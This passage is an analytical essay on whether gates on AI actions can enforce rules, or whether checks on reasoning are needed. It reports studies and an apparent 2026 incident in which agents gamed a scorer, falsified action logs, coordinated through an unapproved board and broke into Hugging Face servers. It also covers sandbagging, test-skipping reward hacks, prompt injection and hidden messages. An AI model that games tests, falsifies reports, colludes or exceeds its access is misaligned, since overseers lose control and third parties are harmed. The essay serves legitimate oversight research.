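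Some safety properties are unenforceable too. If the researcher must destroy each sample within thirty days, a violation is definite on day 31. Halting the researcher on day 30 doesn't prevent it, because the sample stays in the freezer while time passes. Schneider points out that a monitor could enforce a deadline counted in the program's own steps, since a halted program takes no more steps, but that rule wouldn't ensure that the sample is destroyed within thirty days. Basin (2012) refines the theory by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

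In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert its own, and they called such a monitor an edit automaton. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This isn't a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives, so that no money leaves the account if none does. A gate that has to allow or block each payment immediately can't retrieve the money if it allows a payment that is never confirmed, and if it blocks a payment, it may interfere with a run that would have obeyed the rule.

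Holding an action back until another event happens works only if that event can happen without the action. A bank can hold a transfer until a second person approves it, but a supplier can't hold a researcher's order for a sample until the researcher has destroyed the sample, because the sample would never arrive.

### Identical orders for different ends

Some rules fail for a simpler reason. Let *E*(*c*) be the action trace of a computation *c*, and let a check be any function *f* that returns "flag" or "pass" for a trace. Suppose *c*₁ breaks a rule, *c*₂ obeys it, and both have the same action trace:

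*E*(*c*₁) = *E*(*c*₂), so *f*(*E*(*c*₁)) = *f*(*E*(*c*₂)).

If the shared verdict is "flag", the check wrongly flags *c*₂, which is innocent, and if it is "pass", the check misses the violation in *c*₁. A more sophisticated check would have the same problem, because it would receive the same input in both cases. Randomizing the verdict doesn't help either. If the check flags this trace with probability *p*, it wrongly flags *c*₂ with probability *p* and misses *c*₁ with probability 1 − *p*. These error probabilities add up to one, so the check is no better than tossing a coin.

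Two licensed digital minds might order the same amount of the same listed material from the same supplier, one to test a vaccine and the other to start an outbreak. A rule against ordering material to cause harm prohibits only the second order, but the supplier receives two identical requests. If a thousand licensed researchers place this order and one of them plans an outbreak, a check on the orders is certain to stop that one only if it blocks all thousand.

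A government can avoid the problem by leaving purpose out of the rule, as the action rule does, but then the licensed plotter gets the material. The plotter will eventually have to do something that a vaccine researcher wouldn't, such as moving the material out of the laboratory, so the government can also make a rule about that step. Such a rule works if the step comes before the harm. If the two minds act identically until it is too late to intervene, a gate will still either miss the plotter or raise a false alarm about the researcher.

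Context can also help a checker distinguish identical actions. Ray built 123 pairs of cases from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents. Both cases in a pair had the same action and instruction text, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from untrusted data that a tool had returned. A judge that saw only the action would have to guess which case was which. When three small language models were also given the source of the instruction, the largest, with seven billion parameters, rated the unauthorised case as more suspicious in about 97% of pairs. A model with three billion parameters did so in 56%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

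The missing fact in that experiment was who had authorised the action. Claude Code's gate gets this information from the user's messages. Records of authorisation wouldn't help tell the two researchers apart, because they have the same licence and would presumably give the supplier the same explanation.

Supporters of checking reasoning can cite a more general theorem. Ray shows that any fixed body of information has a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. No combination of checks using the same information can beat that trade-off, and adding information never makes it worse. The agent's reasoning could be the information that separates the two researchers. However, the theorem concerns the best possible use of the information, and a real classifier can use extra text badly, as Anthropic's did when it received the agent's prose. Ray also assumes that the information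 doesn't depend on the gate, but an agent that knows somebody is reading its reasoning might think or write differently.

### What changes when the program is an AI agent

Ray lists four assumptions of the older theory that may not hold for AI agents. The theory assumes that a monitor can tell whether an action breaks the rule, but a classifier can be wrong about whether an email contains personal information. It also lets some monitors delay or withdraw actions, but nobody can withdraw an email once it's sent. An agent's actions contain data, such as names and amounts, with no limit on the possible values, so nobody can list all the actions in advance. And text written by strangers can influence what the agent tries to do next. Ray proves separate results under different assumptions rather than one theorem that covers all four problems.

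Ray assumes a perfect detector and a gate that decides whether to allow each irreversible action before it happens. The gate must block every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that a gate can do this exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which beginnings of a run are still acceptable. Such a gate is straightforward to build because it only has to refuse any action that would make a violation definite.

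The gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule isn't a safety property, it forbids some trace even though every finite beginning of that trace is also the beginning of a permitted one. The gate has to allow each step because the run might still turn out to be permitted, so it ends up allowing the whole forbidden trace.

Ray describes two systems that behave identically when no gate is present. After a block, one behaves safely, while the other may attempt a new violation. Suppose that 10% of first proposals and 10% of the second system's new attempts are violations, and that the detector provides no useful information. A gate that tolerates no violations would then wrongly block 0.9 actions per run in the first system and 1.8 in the second. Recordings made without the gate can't reveal this difference, so developers have to run the agent with the gate on to measure how many actions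 it wrongly blocks.

Ray also shows how to guarantee a limit on the share of runs with a violation, even when the detector makes mistakes. For runs of *H* steps, a developer collects known violations and sets the detector's threshold so that it misses at most δ/*H* of them at each step. The share of runs with a violation is then at most δ on average, provided that future violations resemble the collected ones. For a limit of 5% over a hundred steps, the detector could miss only 0.05% of violations at each step, which a poor detector might achieve only by blocking everything.

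This happened when Ray tried the method on 23 language models acting as judges of single instructions. With a 5% limit on the miss rate, every judge had to block everything because the sample was too small. Ray had only 35 violations and calibrated on half of them at a time. With 17 or 18 examples, the method can't certify a miss rate below about 5.3%, even for a judge that catches every violation. With a 10% limit, the open model Gemma-2-9B passed the test but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

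The guarantee also depends on nobody tampering with what the judge reads. When Ray added a short misleading text to the violations, the miss rates of eight of the eleven judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gates that rely on exact facts, such as an amount or a licence number, are less exposed to this than gates that interpret language.

### Caps on computing power, money and copies

Limits on resource acquisition suit outside enforcement well because a gate can apply them by adding numbers. Let *a*ₜ be the amount that a digital mind acquires at step *t*, and let *C* be the cap. The rule is

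*S*ₜ = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₜ ≤ *C* for every *t*.

The amounts are never negative, so the running sum never falls. Once a trace exceeds the cap *C*, no later step can undo the violation, so the rule is a safety property. The gate stores the current sum *S* and grants a request for *a* more units only if *S* + *a* ≤ *C*. Its answer doesn't depend on why a mind wants the computing power, which is correct because the rule doesn't mention purpose.

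Requests that arrive together can exceed a quota even when each would fit alone. If the researcher has used 60 of 100 units and sends two requests for 30, approving both would bring the total to 120. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that prevents this by counting an approved request against the quota before the action takes effect. They also wrote a program that looks for a permitted version of a refused request. In their example, an agent that has spent 60 of its 100 units asks for 70, and the program reduces the request to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount.

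A cap can also apply to what a mind holds at one time, such as the number of its running copies. If eleven copies run under a limit of ten, deleting one afterward doesn't undo the violation, so this rule is also a safety property. To enforce it, the gate only has to subtract deleted copies from its count as well as add new ones.

A cap on spending is more practical than a cap on wealth, because a gate can block a purchase but not a rise in the price of shares that the mind already owns. In Basin's terms, the monitor can observe the rise but not prevent it. The total for computing power rented by the hour also keeps growing without any new request, so the gate must be able to switch the machines off.

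Simple caps also let rule writers check in advance whether a rulebook can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can always answer this question if the rules may use two counters that go both up and down and may test whether they have reached zero. If each counter only rises, and the rules compare it only with fixed limits, a program can always find the answer, though it might take a long time. Spending caps belong to this simpler class, as do rules such as sending nothing after the user withdraws permission.

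A cap on each party doesn't keep the total under that cap when many parties share ownership. Ray's payment example has a separate counter for each recipient, and every new recipient starts at zero. If each of *n* parties can acquire up to *C*, together they can acquire *nC* without any of them breaking the rule. With a cap of 1,000 processors per company, fifty companies with 900 each would hold 45,000. Splitting purchases over time has the same effect, since a limit of ten units a day allows 3,650 a year.

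A regulator can instead add up the purchases of everyone in a group *G*:

sum of *S*ⱼ,ₜ over all members *j* of *G* ≤ *C*.

This is still a running sum, but the gate needs information about who belongs to *G*. Fifty independent companies could place exactly the same orders as fifty companies secretly controlled by one digital mind. A check on the orders alone would have to treat both groups the same way, either as one buyer or as fifty. Ownership records might distinguish them, so the regulator could require every large buyer to prove who controls it. A cap on total sales to all buyers would work without ownership information, but it would also limit the independent companies.

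Digital minds make the ownership problem worse because they can quickly create new parties by copying themselves. If each copy's counter starts at zero, the mind gets a fresh allowance with every copy. Giving each copy its parent's total doesn't solve this. If a mind that has used 60 of its 100 units makes two copies, the three minds could each use another 40, for a total of 180. To stay within the original limit, the three minds would have to share a single counter or divide the remaining 40 units.

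### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file is a trajectory rule, like a cap. Each action is permitted by itself, but the order matters. A gate that keeps no record of earlier actions can't enforce either rule.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in practice. The company gave some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and found that every step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI points out that developers often design safety controls to judge single actions, which is no longer enough when an agent works for days or weeks.

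OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session so the user can look more closely. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The size of the improvement is unclear because OpenAI gives no counts and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

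Monitoring a trajectory in this way is harder than enforcing a cap. A program can compute the total number of processors, but deciding whether a series of steps bypasses a user's restriction takes judgement. OpenAI wants its monitoring to identify what result a sequence of actions is working towards. That is close to identifying the agent's purpose, but two agents with different purposes may have taken the same steps so far.

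Rule-writers can reduce the need for judgement by describing the forbidden result as a state of the world. For example, a rule could forbid an agent from holding any access right its user didn't grant. A gate could then compare the agent's rights with the user's grants after every step, regardless of how the agent got those rights. This works for results somebody thought to list, but it would miss any new kind of harm.

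### What gates on tool calls cost in use

Three 2026 studies measured how gates affect an agent's useful work. Two also tested prompt injection, an attack that gives an agent hostile instructions, often hidden in data it reads. The third, *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), studied agents that broke an airline's rules without any outside attacker.

| Gate and test | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Tasks completed, without and with the gate |
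|---|---|---|
| Ray, strict gate | 4.7% and 0.4% | 25.4% and 18.0% |
| Ray, lighter gate | 4.7% and 3.2% | 25.4% and 24.3% |
| Sankar and colleagues, read-only permissions | 57.9% and 5.9% | 53.1% and 12.5% |
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service | Not tested | 72.7% and 70.9% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline service | Not tested | 29.6% and 42.0% |

Ray's strict gate stopped most attacks by blocking 78% of all tool calls, and the agent completed about 29% fewer tasks. The lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and barely reduced task completion, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. In a paired test of 389 tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, while five others succeeded only when the gate was present. Ray attributes those five to the agent changing its behaviour after a block.

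Most of the large loss under read-only permissions came from the rule itself. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read customers' records but not change anything, so any task that required a change was bound to fail. In the telecom tests, which rarely required changes, the agents completed about 75% of their tasks with or without the gate, and successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The same gate can therefore reduce task completion very little or a great deal, depending on how well its rules fit the agent's job.

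In the customer-service tests, agents without a gate took at least 33 actions that the written policy forbade. Agents with the gate took none, because the gate is designed to refuse whatever the policy forbids. Task completion depended partly on what information the agent received after a refusal. It fell from 72.7% without a gate to 68.9% when the gate returned only a notice that it had not carried out the action. When the notice also named the broken rule and gave a hint, completion was 70.9%, and the remaining difference from 72.7% could be due to chance.

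Reddy and colleagues found that blocking can raise task success. The software in their simulated airline carried out any properly written request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. An agent could cancel a booking that wasn't eligible, receive no error message and report that it had finished the job. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures they observed left the airline's database in the wrong state without any error.

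The researchers added four short programs that checked each proposed change against the booking records and refused forbidden ones. After a refusal, the agent could try something else, whereas completing a forbidden cancellation would have ruined the task. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 new runs. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

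Nearly all the benefit came from the program that checked cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. The program for baggage changes was right only 2 times out of 42. In one task, the user lied to get a cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without it succeeded at most once. The gate relied on the booking record, so the lie did not affect it.

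With the more capable GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran each task only five times and didn't repeat the experiment. They also wrote the rules from the airline's policy and tested them on the same fifty tasks, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. In a simulated shop whose software already refused most forbidden requests, similar gates brought no improvement. Likewise, the vaccine researcher's gate would be most useful with a supplier that shipped material to anybody and nearly redundant with one that already checked licences.

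Programs like these need rules they can check against a record. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to cover less clear-cut cases by having a language model fill in a fixed set of labels, such as whether part of a command came from an untrusted source. Ordinary software then applies the rules to those labels. *ActGov* reports fewer successful prompt injections with little loss of useful work. The software's decision is predictable from the labels, but a wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision.

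All these gates remain weak at controlling the text a computation outputs. Some of the attacks that Sankar and colleagues tested caused harm through the agent's reply to the customer and needed no forbidden tool call. Those attacks succeeded in 41.0% of customer-service and travel cases without the gate and 30.2% with it.

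## Which catastrophic violations only a check on cognition could catch

Supporters of checking reasoning can point to five kinds of violation that might not show in a system's conduct until it is too late: secret planning before a single irreversible act, deliberate failure on a test, coordination among systems whose individual acts are all permitted, outputs with hidden meanings, and harm done inside the computation. Their case depends on how many of these would escape every check on actions and outputs.

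### Secret planning before one irreversible act

Suppose the vaccine researcher spends a year planning an outbreak without doing anything unusual. An action gate has nothing to flag until the plan requires something from the outside world. The important step is then the decisive act, the last one the researcher has to take before the harm becomes impossible to prevent.

If the decisive act is an unlicensed order for listed material, the gate can stop it even if the planning was long and secret, because the rule forbids the order whatever its purpose. Reading the reasoning might have revealed the danger months earlier, but the gate would have blocked the order anyway.

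Gates make mistakes, which is a reason to add another check, but that check needn't read the reasoning. A plot with one irreversible act needs only one mistake to succeed. If a gate missed 17% of forbidden acts, as Claude Code's did in Anthropic's test on overeager agents, about one such plot in six would succeed. Adding a monitor that recognised half of all plots from the reasoning would lower the 17% to 8.5%, while adding a second gate as good as the first would lower it to 2.9%, provided that the added check's errors were unrelated to the first gate's. Both results may be too optimistic, since a plotter with a year to prepare could look for orders that gates misjudge. A gate that compares each order with a licence register leaves fewer such orders to find.

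The decisive act may instead look permitted. A licensed researcher could order the material it always orders, or send a health agency a vaccine design with a harmful flaw. The gate checks this act in time but has no grounds to block it, because an innocent researcher could do the same thing. The first outside evidence of the violation might be the outbreak.

Institutions can make such cases rarer without checking cognition, by keeping the act reversible. If the agency tests every design for two years before anyone receives the vaccine, sending the design is no longer decisive, and the tests will catch a flaw that appears within two years but miss one that appears after five. Only a check on cognition could warn of a plan that relies on such a delayed flaw, where each step looks like ordinary work and no test reveals the harm in time.

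The decisive act may also bypass the gate, perhaps through an unmonitored network connection. Finding or opening such a route usually takes some action, which may leave signs elsewhere, but somebody has to notice them before the plotter uses the route. A check on reasoning might catch the search for such a route, but it would have to run on equipment that the plotter couldn't reach. Otherwise, the plotter could disable it along with the gate.

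No AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe in any of these ways, but researchers have seen agents write about an unauthorised act well before committing it.

### What agents wrote before the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation.

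OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scorer. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared system that supplied their software. About 700 joined the attack. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

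The table below compares the outside signs with the reasoning, using METR's account, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. METR reconstructed many of the times, so they may be slightly off.

| Date (UTC) | Visible from outside the agents | In the agents' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
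| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models reaching the open internet from their sandbox | Outside METR's investigation |
| 26–27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which OpenAI traces to an improvised message board | An agent notices that others have made a bulletin board |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy traffic causes an outage | METR saw no transcripts from this day |
| 9 July, 08:00 | An agent raises the need for Hugging Face credentials on a new board | The same agent wonders whether anyone has them |
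| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent posts working credentials | It calls them a major breakthrough |
| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to release private data | It confirms that the method works |

The reasoning therefore showed the interest in credentials about 45 hours before the first successful intrusion. That fits OpenAI's replay of the incident, in which its newer monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. The plan to break into the servers took shape later. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours of the first success, often without a clear idea of how it would help them. A monitor that waited for a detailed plan would have given much less than 45 hours' warning.

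Many agents also wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Inspectors could use such a line to show that an agent knew its act was unauthorised, just as they might ask what the researcher with the lapsed licence knew. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting the misconduct to humans or anyone else outside the group, and none of them reported it.

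The incident is good evidence that reasoning can give early warning, but an outside check could have caught much of this too. The agent raised the need for credentials in a message, which is an output. A gate can also forbid the use of other people's credentials regardless of why an agent wants them. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking because this was a hacking test, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, but METR didn't check this claim. Outside signs had also appeared weeks earlier, and the June alert didn't stop the evaluation.

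One of METR's findings does support reading the reasoning. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of their own action logs, so that the log showed one command when the computer had run another. They were trying to deceive a scorer they believed would read the log, although OpenAI's scorer didn't. They showed no interest in altering their reasoning, and METR isn't sure why. An inspector with only the logs would have been wrong about some actions, whereas the agents discussed the falsification openly in their reasoning. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. This kind of falsification can defeat a check that relies on the agent's own computer to report its actions, but not a gate that controls the command itself.

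Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that reading reasoning on this scale offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. METR's experience partly supports this. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of that went on analysing the message board. It had to rely on AI analysts, which made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. A live monitor could be more selective and much cheaper. OpenAI's replay suggests that such a monitor can work on a known incident, but doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise on an ordinary day.

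### Deliberate failure in a test

Suppose a government gives laboratory access only to digital minds that can't design a dangerous pathogen, and sets an exam to find out which ones can. A candidate that could answer 80% of the questions deliberately answers only 30%, because it wants access. The examiner sees only the score, so they can't distinguish this candidate from one that knew just 30% of the answers. The deception becomes visible from outside when the mind uses its hidden ability, after it has already been given access to the laboratory.

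That is too late only if the false score also led officials to remove the last defence, the laboratory's gate, which blocks unlicensed orders and controls what leaves the building. The government could avoid this by treating all candidates as capable and basing its safeguards on what their access makes possible. This doesn't require inspecting their reasoning, but it burdens candidates that really are harmless. Officials could also compare exam results with daily work, but they would find no mismatch if a candidate's job had never required the ability.

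Reading a model's reasoning has its most direct use in detecting deliberate underperformance on tests, because whether the model is unable or unwilling to do a task depends on its cognition. Researchers have observed AI models underperforming deliberately, and much of what they know about this behavior comes from reasoning traces. They can't easily tell how common it is, because a model that underperformed without writing about it could go unnoticed. The claim that a faked score could lead to a catastrophe still rests only on argument.

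In a related case, the Hugging Face incident, some agents agreed to run experiments for the group that would probably ruin their own tasks. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational." Its reasoning showed that it chose to risk failing, which a failing score alone would not have shown. Such agents weren't hiding an ability, though, and several believed they had already lost their chance of passing. METR's questions didn't cover faked weakness, so its findings don't show whether any agents in the incident did that.

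### Coordination through permitted acts

A hundred digital minds could each order a small amount of listed material under a valid licence and together obtain enough for an attack. A gate that checks each mind separately would allow every order. A cap on their combined purchases would reveal the problem while the orders were still coming in, but only if the regulator knew the minds were connected or capped the combined purchases of all buyers. Otherwise, the first sign may come when one of them collects the material, which is probably too late unless collecting it is a forbidden act that a gate can block.

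Reading the minds' reasoning may help less here than with a lone plotter, because only one of the hundred traces may contain the plan. The others might contain just a colleague's request and a decision to help. In the Hugging Face incident, one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with this coordinator. Newcomers often joined a team without thinking much about whether it would help with their own tasks. One agent that had promised to run a risky experiment on its own target program reasoned, "We should obey collective." Someone who read only that trace might learn little about what the collective was trying to do.

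Messages between the participants can reveal more, and they are outputs. METR reconstructed much of the incident by tracing more than 70,000 messages and files to the agents that wrote and read them. There is a strong reason not to treat messages between copies of a digital mind as private thought, because if inspectors couldn't read them, an action-level check would lose its best evidence of a conspiracy among the copies.

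Copies might also coordinate without sending any messages. Because they have the same training, they might arrive at the same plan separately, each expecting the others to do so too. METR saw a harmless version of this when, it believes, two agents independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. If copies planned an attack this way, each one's reasoning trace might contain the whole plan, but no message would mention it. Apart from a cap on their combined purchases, reading the reasoning might be the only check that could catch the plan before they acted.

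AI agents have therefore coordinated on a large scale, but those in the incident broke the rules. OpenAI hadn't approved the message board, and the attack was outside the agents' tasks. A catastrophe caused entirely by permitted acts and silent coordination on a harmful plan both remain hypothetical.

### Outputs with a concealed meaning

The researcher's report to a health agency could contain a phrase that signals an accomplice to begin an attack. To a check on outputs, the report would be indistinguishable from ordinary scientific text. A gate could still stop the plot if the accomplice had to place an unlicensed order. But if the report contained dangerous knowledge in a form that only the accomplice recognised, nobody could take it back after delivery. The agency could reduce the risk by limiting who receives such reports and accepting only the information it needs, such as figures on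 a standard form. If a hidden message could still get through, the researcher's reasoning might be the only place where its meaning appeared.

A study of AI models shows how much of its reasoning a model can leave out of its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave twelve open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer from a leaked source. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords related to the hint.

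| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share of all influenced cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of the influenced cases, somebody who read only the answer would have missed an influence that the reasoning mentioned. Of the 9,222 cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer omitted it in 63%. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have missed the influence in about 12% of all the influenced cases, and in nearly all of those, neither text mentioned the hint.

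The share of cases with keywords only in the reasoning varied widely across models, from 19.6% to 94.7%. It was also higher for hints that offered improperly obtained information (62.7%) than for hints that cited a professor (38.7%).

Keyword matching is a rough method. Words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint, especially in a long trace, and a model could acknowledge the hint in words the search would miss. Young also counts a case as influenced whenever the answer matches the hint's wrong suggestion, but some models may have made that mistake without the hint's help. The 11.8% could therefore overstate how often a real influence is mentioned in neither text.

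Omitting an influence is also much less serious than hiding a message. Young suggests that the gap is a by-product of training rather than intentional deception. The study supports the claim that reasoning can contain relevant facts the output leaves out, but it doesn't show that a monitor would find a deliberate code.

The Hugging Face transcripts include messages that outsiders struggled to understand. The agents packed technical shorthand into single lines, which other agents often seemed to understand immediately, even when the lines appeared to lack context. METR suggests that copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks may share enough background to fill in what is missing. An inspector could miss the meaning of such messages even though nobody had tried to hide it.

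Some concealment was also intentional. One agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics. An outside check of the change itself, rather than the agent's description of it, could have caught this. So misleading outputs have occurred, but a catastrophe caused by a hidden message has only been argued to be possible. METR didn't do a general search for hidden messages in the agents' outputs, so its report isn't evidence that there were none.

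### Victims inside the computation

In all the cases so far, the harm eventually reaches the outside world, but it might never do so if the victims exist inside the computation. Nick Bostrom suggested the term "mindcrime" for thinking that does moral harm in itself, for example because an AI's computations contain conscious beings who suffer.

Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes four ways an AI could create conscious beings within its computation. An AI that tries to predict people might model them in so much detail that the models are people too. It might model imagined civilisations on other worlds in the same detail. One of its components could be conscious because that was the most efficient design. The AI could also create and erase many conscious versions of itself while deciding how to change its program.

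The first possibility comes from an argument about prediction in *Nonperson Predicates*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Astronomers came to predict the planets very precisely by calculating their positions moment by moment, and the most accurate model of a person may similarly be a detailed simulation. If asked whether it was conscious, the simulation would say yes for much the same reasons as the person would. An AI might create trillions of such models and discard each one when it failed to match the evidence.

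The vaccine researcher could do this without wanting to hurt anyone. To forecast how travellers would react to an outbreak, it might simulate a million of them, including parents who watch their children die. The only output would be a graph of passenger numbers, produced after the suffering had ended. An outside check would reveal the graph and a large computing bill, and might never reveal anything else.

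The usual case for private thought depends on the thought being harmless, or at least belonging to the thinker alone. Neither is true of a simulated traveller who can suffer. She is someone other than the researcher, even though she exists within the researcher's thinking, and running the simulation harms her. The act requirement therefore doesn't protect the researcher. Mendlow's right of mental integrity still protects the researcher's mind, but the traveller would have a claim to protection too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like child protection services, and that rules may have to restrict harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thought.

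This argument doesn't justify searching the rest of the researcher's thoughts, because thinking about suffering is different from creating someone who suffers. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a well-off digital actor to play a character in pain, as long as the performance didn't create an inner character who felt the pain. The topic of a thought is therefore a poor guide to whether it has victims. A reasoning trace may describe torture without harming anyone. An inspector who understood every trace perfectly could still miss a million victims of a dry calculation about airports, so they would need a test of the computation itself.

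### Nonperson predicates

Yudkowsky proposes a test that he calls a nonperson predicate. For any computation *c*, the predicate *N* must satisfy one condition:

if *c* is a person, then *N*(*c*) = 1.

The predicate *N* must return 1 if the computation *c* is a person, and may return either 0 or 1 if it isn't. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that *c* is not a person, while a result of 1 means "don't know". Several imperfect predicates can be used together, because a computation is safe to run if any one of them returns 0.

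A predicate that always returned 1 would meet the condition, but it would approve nothing, so the researcher couldn't run even a simple epidemic model. A useful predicate has to approve most ordinary computations quickly, including some complicated models of human behaviour. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't have such a predicate.

Arbital gives several reasons why such a predicate is hard to find. Somebody would have to know at least one thing that consciousness requires, or one property that rules out personhood. Approving a whole type of program in advance is also risky, because even a simulation of gravity, with enough moving bodies, could in principle act as a computer that runs a person. If a predicate blocked the most obvious detailed models of people, an AI looking for the next most accurate model could end up with a person that the predicate failed to recognise.

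The test could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. If developers asked an advanced AI which computations are people, it might simulate people to work out the answer. In a discussion of the Arbital entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that this is a serious obstacle, arguing that an AI with only a basic understanding of human views could avoid the worst cases and ask humans about doubtful ones. Yudkowsky replies that classifying computations correctly may require a very deep understanding of people, and that an AI might have to simulate many of them to gain it. They disagree mainly about how much an AI must know to recognise a dangerous computation, which nobody has tested.

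### Computing load or inspection

A regulator without such a test could measure computing load instead. Bostrom and Shulman hold that significant consciousness requires significant computation. If they are right, the regulator could use load as a crude nonperson predicate and approve every computation below some threshold.

Let *m* be the smallest amount of computation that can produce one second of significant experience, and let *L* be the total amount that a simulation uses. The simulation can contain at most *L*/*m* seconds of such experience. The regulator can measure *L* from outside, but nobody knows *m*. A regulator who overestimates *m* will approve simulations that have victims. Bostrom and Shulman also note that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree, though they add that these theories, or the literal readings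 of them, could be wrong.

Even with the right value of *m*, the meter gives only an upper limit on suffering. If *m* is one unit and the researcher's simulation uses 3.6 million units, the simulation could contain up to 1,000 hours of somebody's suffering, or none. A weather forecast that used as much computation would get the same reading. A strict cap would stop both, along with the researcher, whose own mind would presumably exceed the cap.

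An inspector who looked inside could learn much more, such as whether the simulation treats travellers as averages or as individuals with memories and feelings. Bostrom and Shulman suggest making their digital inspector's source code public so that anyone could verify how it works. But the inspector would still need something like a nonperson predicate to judge whether the simulation contains people. It would also have to avoid replaying a suspicious simulation carelessly, because on Bostrom and Shulman's view, running a program twice produces twice as much experience, including any suffering.

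Mindcrime is the least supported of the five concerns. Nobody has observed it, and Bostrom and Shulman think it isn't obvious whether current AI systems are conscious. The number of possible victims could make almost any inspection look worthwhile under the expected-loss inequality, but nobody can estimate how many victims an inspection would save.

If a government decided to act, it could choose which simulations to inspect by their computing load and leave the researcher's other reasoning unread. It would probably inspect the epidemic model but not the researcher's notes. If the inspector couldn't rule out that the model contained people, pausing and storing the simulation would be safer than deleting it, because deletion could kill the people the inspection was meant to protect.

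## Whether reasoning stays informative once it is checked

A check on reasoning can reveal a hidden plan only if the plan keeps appearing in the reasoning once the checks have begun. That depends partly on what inspectors do with what they find. They might only read the vaccine researcher's reasoning. They might act on it, for example by blocking an order or opening an inquiry. Or they might train against it, changing the researcher so that it has fewer of the thoughts they object to. A developer can favour reading reasoning and oppose training against it, as OpenAI does, though debates about monitoring often treat these policies as one.

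### Penalising bad thoughts in training

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments at OpenAI. The first monitored one of the company's most advanced models of the time as it trained on programming tasks. The model had to add features to some software and was rewarded if the software passed unit tests, short programs that check whether code works. It found two ways to cheat on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them.

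The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, to look for cheating. One version of this monitor saw only the agent's commands and outputs, and the other also saw its reasoning.

| Cheat | Caught from actions alone | Caught with the reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

About 81% of the action monitor's alarms matched one of these two cheats, compared with 77% for the monitor that also read the reasoning. The other alarms weren't necessarily false, because the monitors checked for any kind of cheating.

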